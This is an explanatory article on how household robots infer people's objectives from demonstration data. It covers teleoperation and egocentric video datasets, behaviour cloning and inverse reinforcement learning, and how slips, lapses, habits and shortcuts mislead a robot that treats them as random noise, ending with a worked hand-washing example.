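# Inferring household robot objectives from demonstrators with systematic biases

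## How do household robots learn from people, and what does it mean to infer an objective?

Household robots do domestic chores such as washing clothes, wiping tables and putting food away. Engineers can program a factory robot movement by movement because every part arrives in the same place. Objects in a kitchen don't stay in fixed places, so developers now mostly train household robots on recordings of people doing chores. Each recording is a demonstration, and the person in it is the demonstrator, whether or not they mean to teach. The objective is what the demonstrator wants the chore to achieve, including how it should and should not be done.

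Inferring an objective is harder than reproducing a demonstration, because people's actions do not always reflect what they want. People spill things, forget steps and take shortcuts. Some of these departures recur in a pattern, which researchers call a systematic bias, and collecting more recordings does not average them out. A robot that mistakes the bias for a preference will repeat it in every kitchen where it works.

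### What the recordings contain

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot remotely while a computer records what the robot senses and how it moves. Potter (2026) describes the usual setup in *How to Train Your Robot*. The operator uses controls connected directly to the robot to guide it through a task such as folding a shirt, and the system combines the robot's state with the images from its cameras. The job can be very repetitive. Fernando Flores, an operator featured in The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026), can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

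BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026) is an open dataset of this type, with more than 500 hours of recordings. People steered a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with grippers for hands, through chores in real homes in Southeast Asia, such as setting the table, restocking the fridge, sweeping the floor and washing clothes. The files contain stereo video from the head and both wrists, the positions of 29 joints, the movements of the grippers, and readings of the robot's balance and travel. The published list of sensors does not include touch. Annotators divided the work into subtasks, applying 161 different labels about 148,000 times. Each label identifies the step but not why the operator did it that way.

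Potter notes that people steering a robot often get no tactile feedback from the object they are moving, that the controls are clumsy, and that only a fraction of the data is useful for training. The lack of touch affects what anyone can infer from the recordings. When a teleoperated gripper bangs a plate down, the operator may well have wanted to set it down gently but been unable to feel the contact. Each hour of data also takes an hour of robot time and an hour of a person's time.

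Video of people doing chores with their own hands is far cheaper. The most useful form is egocentric video, recorded by a camera on the head or chest of the person doing the task. NVIDIA, a chip maker that also develops robot models, has released 100,000 hours of it, and Docca (2026) confirms in *Practice Makes Precise* that the company trained its own latest model on those hours. The released video is part of a collection called Human-1M. According to O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, it comes with continuous head and hand tracking and descriptions in words, and NVIDIA has kept another 900,000 hours private. O’Shei also notes that such footage lacks joint forces, touch, and the physical limits of the robot that will eventually do the job.

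Other video datasets have much less annotation. BitRobot's *RoboCap IKEA 500*, a set of recordings of people assembling furniture, has no task labels, hand positions or object states, and no record of which piece of furniture each person is building. Anyone who trains on it has to work out from the images what the person was trying to build before judging whether they built it correctly.

Companies pay for this footage. 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, describes a seamstress in a Chinese clothing factory who earns an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a camera on her head while she sews. Many of her colleagues do not much care where the videos go. The American robot maker Figure pays members of the public for clips of cooking and tidying at home, and they had uploaded 37.5 million by October 2026. The retailer JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours within two years, with help from up to 600,000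 people. Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, reports on Memories.ai, a startup that has gig workers film themselves for the same purpose and whose customers include three frontier AI laboratories.

Few of these people are teaching in the ordinary sense. Someone paid a small hourly supplement to wear a head camera while chopping an onion probably chops it the way they always do, without slowing down or exaggerating the safe grip as they would when showing a child. This makes the footage realistic, but it also means the footage includes bad habits they would leave out if they were teaching.

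### Copying what people did

A state is the situation at a given moment, including where the cup stands, how full it is, and how the arm lies. An action is what the robot does next, typically a small movement of its joints. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. Real robots cannot observe the state directly, so their policies choose actions based on camera images and joint readings.

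Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions. The training software gives the model the images and joint readings from one moment in a recording and has it predict the next movements. It then compares the prediction with the recorded movements, adjusts the model to shrink the difference, and repeats this over the whole dataset. No part of the procedure represents why the demonstrator moved that way. If operators knocked the cup against the edge of the table on one pour in five, a policy that fits their data perfectly will also knock it at the same rate.

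Much of the current work on home robots does this with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A prominent example is π0.7, which the company Physical Intelligence published in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, built it on a network that could already interpret images and text, and added a smaller network that generates a short run of movements at a time. The whole has about five billion parameters. Training maximises, to a close approximation, the average over the dataset of

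log π(next actions | recent observations, prompt)

where π is the policy. In words, training makes the recorded movements as probable as possible, given what the robot saw and the prompt that went with it. This is behaviour cloning with an instruction attached.

Ai and colleagues wanted to train on poor and failed demonstrations as well as good ones, but they warn that naive training would average together different ways of doing a task. If half the demonstrators carry a cup to the left of a laptop and half to the right, the average path runs over the laptop. So they included in each episode's prompt its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a mark on any stretch where the robot made a mistake, such as failing to grasp an object or doing the wrong subtask. Human annotators supplied the scores and marks. When the robot is working, its user can prompt it for high quality, high speed and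 no mistakes.

Here the training data does include a judgement about the objective, though a coarse one. An annotator can see a dropped spoon, but it is less clear whether they would mark down a smooth, confident performance that left out a step. Ai and colleagues remark that faster episodes are often better, with fewer mistakes. That seems right for folding a shirt, but skipping a step also shortens an episode, so the speed label, which counts timesteps, can't be used to distinguish a skilled performance from an incomplete one.

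NVIDIA's GR00T 2, released in November 2026, is a "world action model". An ordinary VLA model predicts only movements, but GR00T 2 also predicts the camera images that will follow from them. This lets it learn from human video, which shows the results of actions but contains no robot movements. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that the training data included about 403,000 hours of egocentric human video, 10,000 hours of people using hand-held grippers, and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. As NVIDIA increased the amount of human video in a controlled comparison, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%. With an earlier model, GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA had found that going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video more than doubled average task completion. These gains give companies a strong commercial reason to keep adding footage of ordinary people.

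A model that predicts consequences is still a model of what people do. If the people in its training videos tend to leave the tap dripping, the most accurate prediction of the next image includes a dripping tap. The model is not trained to infer whether they wanted the tap to drip.

General-purpose AI models have also begun to control robots without much specialised training. 易 reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of the tasks in another simulated benchmark, though it took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action. More often, such a model supervises a faster one. In NVIDIA's set-up, a reasoning model plans the job and checks progress while GR00T 2 does the grasping and inserting, which raised the success rate for assembling three kinds of toy from between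 71% and 84% to 97% or 98%. These systems do have a goal in words, the instruction, but an instruction such as "Clean up the kitchen" states rather little of what the person giving it wants.

### Scoring outcomes

Some developers go beyond copying and have the robot practise. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries things, receives a score, and shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Physical Intelligence used it in November 2025 to raise the success rate and throughput (the amount of work done in a given time) of a model called π*0.6. Both are reasonable goals, but the company chose them rather than inferring them from anyone's behaviour.

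A learned value model, a network that estimates how promising a state is, comes a step closer to inference. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one on human videos to estimate how near a scene is to success at the task. They trained two other models on the same sort of footage: a policy that proposes wrist and hand movements, and a dynamics model that predicts what those movements will do. When their robot failed but could still recover, the software sampled several corrections, predicted where each would lead, and added the one with the highest value to the training data. Across seven real tasks, such as opening a rice cooker and putting food in, or putting socks in a drawer and closing it, success rose from 40% to 81%.

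On five of these tasks, they compared methods. Plain behaviour cloning of expert demonstrations reached 41.3%, while their method reached 85.3%. The strongest rival method reached 76.0%, so a good part of the advantage over cloning does not depend on this particular design. A robot seems to gain a lot from having some measure of the goal, but this one measures completion. A scene with the socks in the drawer and the drawer shut can score close to success even if some of the socks are wet and the owner would not have wanted those in there.

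### Inferring the objective

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's objective from their behaviour. It represents the objective as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, higher for what the person wants more, and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward function and looking for behaviour that earns a high total reward. The robot can then derive a value model from the inferred reward function, since the value of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from there onwards.

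To run the search backwards, a researcher has to assume something about how wants turn into behaviour. The technical name for that process is the planner. It stands for everything that lies between a person's reward function and the movements of their hands, including attention, memory, skill and routine. A perfect planner would always pick the option with the highest reward, and then a single spilled drop would prove that the person wanted to spill it. Researchers therefore commonly use something more forgiving, the Boltzmann model:

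P(option) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to the exponential of β times its reward. The rationality coefficient, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1. In a chore with many steps, an option is a whole sequence of actions, and its reward is the sum of the rewards from each step.

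A person is carrying a full cup of tea to the table, and an open laptop is in the way. They can walk round the laptop or reach across it. If they care about the laptop, walking round might have a reward of 2 and reaching across a reward of 1. With β = 1, the model gives walking round a probability of e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. With β = 5, the probability is above 99%.

The robot has to reason in the other direction, from the person's actions to the rewards. Suppose it starts out thinking the person is equally likely to be careful, with the rewards above, or hurried, with the two numbers swapped. It then sees the person reach across the laptop. With β = 1, a hurried person would do this 73% of the time and a careful person 27% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the robot should be 73% confident that the person is hurried. Two more crossings would raise its confidence to 95%. With β = 5, a single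 crossing would raise it above 99%.

The same behaviour can thus support either mild suspicion or near certainty, depending on a number that the designer often has to supply. The formula also treats each crossing as an independent choice, which suits an occasional mistake much better than a routine.

Company publications give little sign that home robots use IRL. π0.7 is trained to make recorded actions probable, GR00T 2 predicts actions and images, and π*0.6 adds practice aimed at success and speed. As far as these accounts show, the systems contain no reward function for the householder's wishes, so nobody could inspect one to see how it treats laptops. IRL seems to remain mainly a research method. Its vocabulary is still useful for the robots people are building, because what a person wanted can differ from what they did whether or not a model represents the difference.

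### Why a copying robot still needs the goal

A robot could perhaps manage with the motion alone if it only worked in the room where it trained, with the same table and cup. Developers want robots that work in new rooms and skills that carry over to new robot bodies. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in kitchens and bedrooms it had never encountered, and had it fold a T-shirt with a robot for which they had no laundry data. π0.7 did about as well as expert operators on their first attempts at steering that robot. Google DeepMind (2026) offers a small VLA model that adapts to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data.

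GR00T 2 goes furthest in transferring skills from people. 易 reports that in one chemistry experiment, a robot fitted and wetted filter paper in a funnel with 65% success after seeing only human demonstrations of the task. A robot arm assembled a toy truck with 60% success from demonstrations people gave with a hand-held gripper. Both robots still needed some general data on how their own bodies move.

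In cases like these, the original motion is of limited use. A two-fingered gripper cannot repeat what five fingers did, and a path that cleared the counter in one kitchen runs into a cupboard in another. The robot has to reproduce the effect instead, such as the paper lying flat in the funnel or the shirt folded into a square. But any demonstration has many effects: the cup ends up on the table, the tea stays in the cup, the laptop stays dry, a drawer stays open, and a few drops land on the floor. A robot in a new kitchen will preserve some of these and not others, so it acts on an assumption about what the person wanted, even if its designers never wrote one down.

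In addition to a written instruction, π0.7 can work from a subgoal image, a generated picture of how the scene should look a moment later. The image can show details that are hard to describe in words, such as how to grip a fridge handle. But a picture of a cup on a table would not show that the robot should have moved the cup around the laptop to get it there.

As robots learn from fewer examples, the contents of each example matter more. Docca reports that GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 new tasks at least once with no demonstrations of them, and that its average success rate was 71% after one demonstration per task and 95% after five. Five demonstrations amount to less than three minutes of robot data, which is convenient for a family that wants to show a robot where the plates go. But if someone forgets a step in one of the five, that step is missing from a fifth of the demonstrations, and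 a robot given only one demonstration has no other to compare it with.

Suppose a kitchen camera records a woman putting a wet cup on a wooden table, a hand's width from a coaster. The same video could have at least three explanations. She may not mind rings on the wood, in which case the robot can put cups directly on it. She may put her cup there every morning out of habit and be annoyed when she notices the ring. Or she may have meant to use the coaster, looked away, and missed. If she acted from habit or in error, the robot should use the coaster.

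## In what ways do people's actions depart from their goals?

A whole chore contains many moments that are as hard to interpret as a cup left beside a coaster. Suppose a man wearing a head camera cooks sausage and eggs in a flat that a company has rented for recording, and then clears up. He lays raw sausages in the pan with his fingers, then cuts up a melon without washing his hands. He spills some milk while pouring it into the eggs, and wipes it up. When the food is ready, he carries the plates to the table and leaves the pan on the heat. Afterwards he puts the clean cups in the cupboard to the left of the sink because he keeps his cups there at home, although the flat's owner keeps hers on the right.

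The man presumably wanted a dry counter, a cold hob, cups where their owner would look for them and a meal that made nobody ill. A robot that copied the recording would therefore repeat four errors. These errors have different causes, and the cause of each affects whether anyone can spot it in the recording.

Most of the vocabulary for such errors comes from Donald Norman, Jens Rasmussen and James Reason, who studied them to make equipment and workplaces safer. Researchers disagree about how settled this vocabulary is. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, say that researchers use one of Reason's schemes most often. Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, reviewed models of people who work beside robots and found no widely used classification.

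### Right intention, wrong action

A slip is an action the person did not intend. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents, many of them in kitchens, and built a theory to explain them. An intention such as "drive home" activates a set of learned routines, which he calls schemas. A practised person therefore has to form only the general intention, and can talk or listen to the radio while the schemas run. Each schema starts when the situation matches its trigger conditions closely enough, and a highly active schema can start even when the match is poor.

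This arrangement saves attention, but it also lets the wrong routine start. Norman describes driving to the fish shop along a route that is almost the same as the route home. The driver needs one extra schema to start at the correct turning. If it isn't active enough at that moment, he follows his usual route and arrives home without the fish. Norman calls this a capture error, in which a familiar sequence takes over from a similar one that the person intended. The man with the cups made the same kind of error. He meant to put them away where they belonged, but a cupboard to the left of a sink started the routine from his own kitchen.

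In a description error, the person's description of the intended action is so loose that it also fits the wrong object. One person in Norman's collection put the sugar bowl lid on a coffee cup with the same size opening. Another meant to measure out rice but poured cooking oil into the measuring cup, because both were in glass containers on the counter.

Loss-of-activation errors happen when a schema fades before it is carried out. People forget to put water in the coffee maker, do steps in the wrong order, or open the refrigerator and forget why. They can also lose track of what they have already done, like the person who began pouring a second kettle of boiling water into a pot of freshly made tea. Norman counts all of these as slips, but Reason calls the forgotten steps lapses, and his usage has become the common one.

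Norman's categories cover people who choose the wrong action or perform it at the wrong time. They don't really cover the spilled milk, since the man chose the right action at the right moment but poured badly. Rasmussen's work does cover it. According to the summary of his account in Alexander's (1998) *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, errors in highly practised actions come from variations in force, position or timing.

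Leaving the pan on the heat is a lapse that psychologists call a post-completion error. The man's main goal was breakfast, and he had reached it once the food was on the plates. Turning off the hob did nothing further for the meal, and nothing on the table reminded him to do it. Leaving the fridge open after taking out the milk is another example. Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, describes a similar error, in which people believe they have finished a plan and later discover that they left something out, such as a letter still lying on the hall table. These errors make it harder to prepare robot data, because a clip that ends when the plates reach the table doesn't show whether the man turned off the heat.

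According to Reason, omissions are the most common type of error because people can leave out a step in so many ways. They can fail to plan it, forget it while waiting for the right moment, skip it in the middle of the sequence, or fail to notice when checking that it is missing. Interruptions make omissions more likely, since someone who returns to the stove after answering the door may think they had completed more steps than they had.

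### How far the goal controls the action

The theory of slips assumes that people have an intention and then carry it out well or badly. Rasmussen (1983), in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, asked how closely the goal controls behaviour and distinguished three levels of control.

Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious control once the person has decided to act. Cracking an egg is skill-based for anyone who cooks often. In rule-based behaviour, the person follows a stored rule or procedure to put these skilled routines in order, such as turning sausages when they brown on one side. The rule may come from experience, another person or a recipe. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits, as when someone faces a type of hob they have never used. They then have to state the goal to themselves, think of plans, and test them against the goal, either mentally or by trying them.

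People compare plans with an explicit goal only at the knowledge-based level. At the rule-based level, Rasmussen writes, the goal is often not explicitly formulated. The situation triggers a rule that the person has kept because it worked before. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people choose actions for their reward. A cook who turns the sausages after four minutes may be following a rule that suited a cooker he replaced years ago, without considering whether four minutes is still the right time.

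The levels also affect what a robot could learn by asking. Rasmussen observes that people can report the rules they use but can't describe how they control a skilled movement. The man could probably explain why he turns the sausages when he does, but if asked why he tilts the milk jug at a certain angle, he would guess. The boundary between skills and rules is blurry and shifts with training and attention, so a beginner might be able to answer a question that an expert can't.

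### Wrong plans and broken rules

Reason classifies errors by how they relate to the person's intention. If the person meant to act but the action did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If everything went as planned but the result was still wrong, the plan was at fault and the error is a mistake. Blavier and colleagues use making coffee as an example. Someone who absent-mindedly makes tea instead has made a slip, and someone who forgets to make the coffee has had a lapse. Someone who boils the water before putting it in the coffee machine, because they think that is how it's done, has made a mistake.

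Mistakes occur at Rasmussen's two upper levels. At the rule-based level, people can misapply a good rule, apply a bad one, or fail to apply a good one. Reason's example of a bad rule is the technician who rewired a signal box before the Clapham rail disaster and habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. At the knowledge-based level, people have no rule to apply, so they improvise and often get it wrong.

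A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or safe procedure. The person intends the departure but usually does not intend any harm. Reason (2008), in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, distinguishes several kinds:

- Routine violations cut corners. They flourish where the proper way is clumsy and nobody punishes people for ignoring it, and Reason compares them to the muddy tracks that walkers wear across the grass of a park.
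- Optimising violations serve some goal other than the task, such as excitement or relief from boredom. Mariners have sailed too close to other ships to show off their handling. A cook who tosses an egg high in the air is doing something similar.
- Necessary violations, which Reason also calls situational, happen when the person can't do the job within the rules. British railway rules prohibited shunters from standing between wagons as an engine pushed them together, but some couplings were too short to join in any other way.

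He adds exceptional violations, which people commit in rare and unfamiliar emergencies and which matter less in a kitchen.

People commit violations because the benefits are immediate, while the drawbacks are distant and uncertain. In a study of 182 workers on a North Sea platform, four factors accounted for 64% of the variation in how much people broke the rules: whether they expected to break them, whether they saw an opportunity, how skilled they felt, and how well the work was planned. A rival model based on supervision and punishment accounted for only 20%. If that carries over to homes, violations should be much more regular than spills, since a person's expectations and confidence don't change much from day to day.

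The man's unwashed hands could fit almost anywhere in this scheme. If he knew he should wash after touching raw meat and didn't bother, it was a routine violation. If the sink had no soap, it might have been a necessary one. If he never learned the rule, it was a mistake. Or he may have been on his way to the sink and forgotten when the toast popped up. All of these look the same on video. Blavier and colleagues describe the general problem using safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's distinction between an error's visible form and its cause. One form can have several causes, and one cause can take several forms. "Unsafe practice" is a useful label here because it describes what the man did without specifying why.

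### Habits and shortcuts

Habits fit these schemes badly because a habit is a cause of behaviour and not necessarily an error. Reason estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips are "strong habit intrusions", in which a person carries out a complete, well-organised routine that belongs to some other activity. They happen mostly in familiar places such as kitchens and bathrooms, during tasks the person does often and more or less automatically. Most of the time, though, the same routine is correct. When the man reaches to the left of the sink in his own kitchen, he puts the cups where he wants them. The same movement gives the wrong result in the rented flat, so an observer has to know whose kitchen it is to classify the movement.

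Shortcuts are hard to classify as violations, because a violation has to break a rule and most homes have few explicit ones. If the man doesn't warm the plates before serving, he hasn't violated anything unless somebody in the household thinks plates should be warm. Even where a rule exists, Reason allows for "correct violations", in which breaking a bad rule is the right thing to do. A skipped step may therefore be good evidence of what the person wants, if they skipped it because they consider it pointless, but they may equally have skipped it because they were late for work.

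Shortcuts also turn into habits. Reason notes that people often commit a necessary violation to get the job done, find it easier, and continue until it becomes routine. Each time a violation works, they become more likely to repeat it. Suppose the man first skipped washing his hands in a student kitchen where the soap had run out. Ten years later he may cut fruit with unwashed hands without making any decision about it. This would no longer count as a violation, because he isn't departing from the rule deliberately, but a camera would have recorded the same behaviour throughout.

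### What remote control adds

If the man cooked the same breakfast by teleoperation, he would make further errors that have little to do with cooking. He knows what a good pour of milk looks like, but he can't produce one with a robot arm because steering it is new to him. He has to think about a movement that, after decades of practice, he normally makes by hand without thinking, and he gets little or no sense of touch to correct it with.

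Unfamiliar controls can also make a demonstrator forget things. Evidence from aircraft cockpits suggests this, though cockpits are rather different from teleoperation booths. Alexander analysed 245 incidents that airline pilots had reported to a confidential safety system. Inattention played a part in 129 errors in routine actions. The most common distraction was difficulty with faulty or unfamiliar equipment, in 22 cases, followed by interruptions and time pressure, with 20 each. Of the 22 equipment cases, 13 were lapses and 9 were slips. A teleoperator struggling with a gripper might well forget to turn off the hob.

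Norman's collection suggests another hazard, the mode error, in which someone takes an action that would be right if the machine were in a different mode. His most numerous examples came from computers, where people typed one program's commands into another. Someone controlling a robot could easily make the same error if a pedal switched the joysticks between driving its wheels and moving its arms.

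A robot's physical limits can also force its operator to break rules. If a gripper has to stay dry, the operator can't wash it after it touches raw sausage. Unless someone stops the session to clean it, the recording will show the robot handling the sausage and then a melon, however careful the operator is at home.

Reason says fatigue is neither necessary nor sufficient for an error but undoubtedly makes errors more likely, and operators' shifts can be long and repetitive. Practice will reduce the clumsiness, but Reason considers absent-mindedness the penalty for being skilled. An operator who has poured the same cup of coffee a thousand times will therefore spill less but be more likely to pour one when the task calls for something else.

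### The traces that errors leave

A robot can't observe a lapse of memory or a false belief, but it can sometimes observe whether a person corrects an action or repeats it, whether other people do the same thing, and whether the action stops when the kitchen or equipment changes. The table lists the signs expected from each kind of error, which are inferred from the taxonomies and from studies in other settings, not measured in home kitchens.

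| Kind of error | Does the person notice and correct it? | Does it recur? | Do other people share it? | Does it disappear when the setting changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip (spilled milk) | Usually, and often at once | Irregularly | Only where an object invites it, such as a jug that pours badly | Often, with a better jug |
| Lapse (pan left on the heat) | Late or never | Irregularly, and more often after distractions | Often, at the same step | With a reminder, such as a hob that beeps |
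| Mistake (water boiled before it goes in the coffee machine) | Only if the result is visibly wrong | Until the person learns better | Where others hold the same belief | Seldom, because the belief goes with the person |
| Habit (cups in the left-hand cupboard) | Often only when someone looks for the cups | Nearly every time | Others have such habits, but with different cupboards | The error disappears in his own kitchen, though the movement stays |
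| Shortcut or unsafe practice (melon cut with unwashed hands) | Rarely, since nothing seems to go wrong | Regularly | Often | Seldom, unless the setting caused it, as with missing soap |
| Control error in teleoperation (plate banged down) | Sometimes, but the operator may not feel it | Often, with the same controls | Yes, among people using the same equipment | Yes, when the person uses their own hands |

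The column on noticing has the most evidence. Alexander describes an experiment by Carl Martin Allwood in which 16 people solving statistics problems caught 87% of their errors in carrying out a method but only 52% of their errors in choosing one. According to Blavier and colleagues, this is because people can notice a slip from the action itself, which conflicts with their intention, but a mistaken action matches the intention, so only the outcome can reveal it. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation reproduces, Reason writes that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods and remain a matter of debate even after detection.

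Norman points out another reason forgotten steps are hard to notice: if a person forgets both the step and the intention behind it, little remains to alert them or an onlooker. Alexander cites a 1962 hospital study in which observers recorded 93 errors by nine nurses giving out medicines. More than a third were missed doses, and the nurses noticed none of the 93 errors.

In Alexander's own results, however, air traffic controllers caught more than half of each type of error (slips, lapses and mistakes), and she found no significant difference between the types in who detected them. This may be because pilots only report errors that got far enough to matter, so they would rarely report a slip they corrected within a second. Even so, these results are a reason not to treat the table as a set of rules.

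People who notice an error don't always correct it in a way that a camera could see. Sellen and Norman (1992), in *The Psychology of Slips*, describe someone who meant to lock the door without using the chain, but put the chain on while thinking that this was not what they wanted to do. A robot watching a video of this would see a smooth and apparently deliberate action.

People watching can also miss an error when the action is carried out smoothly. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, applied Reason's error categories to robot failures and showed people videos of a robot arm that was meant to put a disposable water bottle in the bin. In one version the robot threw away a reusable thermos instead, and 42% of the people who saw it judged it a success. On a scale from −5 to 5, viewers' confidence in the robot fell by 3.4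 points after a video in which it fumbled the bottle but hardly changed after the thermos video. Annotators who score demonstrations could likewise give full marks to a person who did not wash their hands.

There is less evidence on how often errors recur and which people share them. Reason insists that errors are not random and that certain situations keep producing the same error in different people. Norman declined to give frequencies because observers choose what to write down and their records are incomplete. He thought accurate figures would probably require detailed study of video showing long stretches of ordinary behaviour. Robot companies now own a lot of this kind of video, though they collected it for another purpose.

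Which method can find an error depends on the traces the error leaves. Software that looks for hesitations and corrections within a single recording could find the spilled milk, but it would miss the melon, which the man cuts confidently. Comparing his recording with other people's might reveal the mistake with the pan, if most of them turn off the heat. The same comparison would fail on hand-washing if most people skip it, and could even flag the one careful cook as an anomaly. Filming him in several kitchens would help with the cups. If he always reaches to the left of the sink, wherever the other cups are, he is probably acting from habit. The robot also needs some knowledge of food safety from outside the recordings to recognise that unwashed hands are dangerous.

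### Giving a machine Reason's distinctions

Engineers who model people for safety checks have often described errors by their visible form. Askarpour lists forms such as omitting an action, repeating it, reversing the order, inserting an unrelated action and continuing past the proper end. Software can look for these forms without any theory of the mind, but the form of an error doesn't show what the person was trying to do.

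Ellis, Severyn and colleagues (2025) try to connect the visible form of behaviour with its interpretation in *OntoPret*, an ontology, or formal vocabulary of categories and logical rules that software can reason with. In their example, a worker and a robot collect parts for a kit, and the robot knows the expected sequence. When the worker skips a bin, the robot classes the behaviour as a deviation because it contradicts what the robot expects of someone in that role. Ellis and colleagues then describe the possible causes in Reason's terms. The worker may have forgotten the part (a lapse), wrongly believed that this kit didn't need it (a mistake), or skipped it to save time (a violation). Depending on the cause, the robot might fetch the part, remind the worker or raise an alarm.

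The ontology itself makes fewer distinctions than this discussion. It has three classes of behaviour: task-oriented behaviour, deviation and deception (the last for a poker example). It has no classes for slips, lapses, mistakes or violations. A separate reasoning system would have to tell these apart, and Ellis and colleagues leave both that system and testing in simulation to future work. OntoPret therefore lets a robot record that something unexpected happened, but doesn't yet let it work out why.

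It would also be hard to apply OntoPret to the breakfast instead of an assembly line. A kit has a parts list, but nobody has written down the correct order of steps for making eggs in this household. OntoPret's rules also don't allow a behaviour to be both task-oriented and a deviation, but cutting the melon with unwashed hands gets breakfast made and is unsafe. If the robot had learned what to expect from recordings of people who don't wash their hands, it would class the man's behaviour as expected.

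## What does a robot learn if it treats every departure as random noise?

A robot that can't work out why a cook skipped a step could treat the omission as chance. The Boltzmann model does this, because it attributes whatever the rewards don't explain to chance. This works well for accidents like spilled milk. But if cooks routinely skip washing their hands, the robot can conclude that people dislike washing, and filming more people only makes it more certain.

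### Why more data helps with some errors and not others

Suppose a woman aims milk at the middle of a bowl, and each pour misses by about a centimetre in a random direction. One pour gives the robot only a rough idea of where she was aiming. The average of 100 pours is about ten times as accurate, because misses in opposite directions tend to cancel. If her jug also has a bent spout that sends the milk two centimetres to the left, the average will be about two centimetres off whether the robot sees 100 pours or 10,000, so it will learn the wrong position very precisely.

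Much the same is true of choices between options. In the laptop example, a careful person with β = 1 still reaches across on 27% of crossings. The model predicts about that many, so the robot's estimate of the reward settles near the true value as it sees more crossings. The estimate goes wrong when something other than the reward, such as forgetting, changes the percentage.

### A worked example: washing hands

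In one kitchen study, people attempted to wash their hands on only 17% of the occasions that called for it. Set the reward for not washing at 0 and call the reward for washing r. The Boltzmann model then gives

P(wash) = exp(βr) / (exp(βr) + 1)

and solving for r gives

r = ln(P(wash) / P(not wash)) / β

With β = 1, the reward for washing is ln(0.17/0.83) = −1.59. Because this is negative, the robot infers that people prefer not to wash their hands, and it treats the times they do as random noise.

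But people may simply forget. Suppose that on a fraction f of occasions, washing never crosses their minds, and that on the rest they choose as the Boltzmann model predicts:

P(wash) = (1 − f) × exp(βr) / (exp(βr) + 1)

If people forget 80% of the time, they remember on 20% of occasions and wash on 17%. Their washing rate when they remember is therefore 0.17/0.20 = 0.85, and the reward is ln(0.85/0.15) = +1.73. If they forget 66% of the time, that rate is 0.17/0.34 = 0.5, and the reward is zero.

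| How often people forget | Washing rate when they remember | Reward for washing | Predicted washing rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | −1.59 | 17% |
| 66% of occasions | 50% | 0 | 17% |
| 80% of occasions | 85% | +1.73 | 17% |

All three explanations fit the data equally well. A robot that starts out giving them equal probability will still do so after a million occasions. The data rule out only forgetting rates above 83%, since people can't wash more often than they remember to. Below that limit, the reward could be −1.59 or any higher number. The plain Boltzmann model gives the lowest value, −1.59, because it assumes that nobody forgets.

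More data makes the robot more confident in that choice. After 100 occasions, a 95% confidence interval for the reward runs from about −2.1 to −1.1. After 10,000, it runs from −1.64 to −1.53. If people forget 80% of the time, the true value is +1.73, far outside both intervals.

The error grows when the robot acts on what it has inferred. A robot trained by behaviour cloning would wash its gripper about 17% of the time, the same rate as people. A robot that used the wrong model to infer a reward of −1.59, and then maximised it, would never wash, so it would be less hygienic than the robot that copied people. With a reward of +1.73, it would wash every time.

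A recording can also make a sensible action look like an error. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out that a dataset may lack information the person had when they acted. They focus on hospitals, but the same problem arises in kitchens. A man who sniffs a full carton of milk and pours it down the sink seems wasteful to a robot that has only the video, which doesn't record the smell. Benac and colleagues look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the person's actions look optimal. If a small change is enough, the apparent error may be due to information missing from the recording.

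### Why the wrong model can be worse than no data

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much damage a wrong model of the demonstrator does. They simulated the demonstrators because nobody can assign a real person a particular bias or look up that person's true reward function.

Chan and colleagues simulated people who planned with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the reward for the best action there plus the slightly discounted value of the next state. They made these people irrational by changing one part of the equation at a time. Replacing the best action with a noisy choice gives the Boltzmann model. Inflating the probability of good outcomes gives an optimist, and cutting off the future after a few steps gives a myopic person. Other changes produced people who overestimate their control over chance events, weigh losses and gains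 unevenly, care only about the best moment of an experience, or discount the future too steeply.

They put these people in 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The robot watched up to 30 steps at a time and used Bayes' rule to update its probability for each reward function. Its score was the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Lower is better, and giving all 64 equal probability scores 4.16.

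When the robot assumed that biased people were Boltzmann choosers with β = 10, its inferences were far worse than when it used the correct model. Whether the robot had the correct model mattered much more than which bias the person had. In some cases, the robot would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial probabilities.

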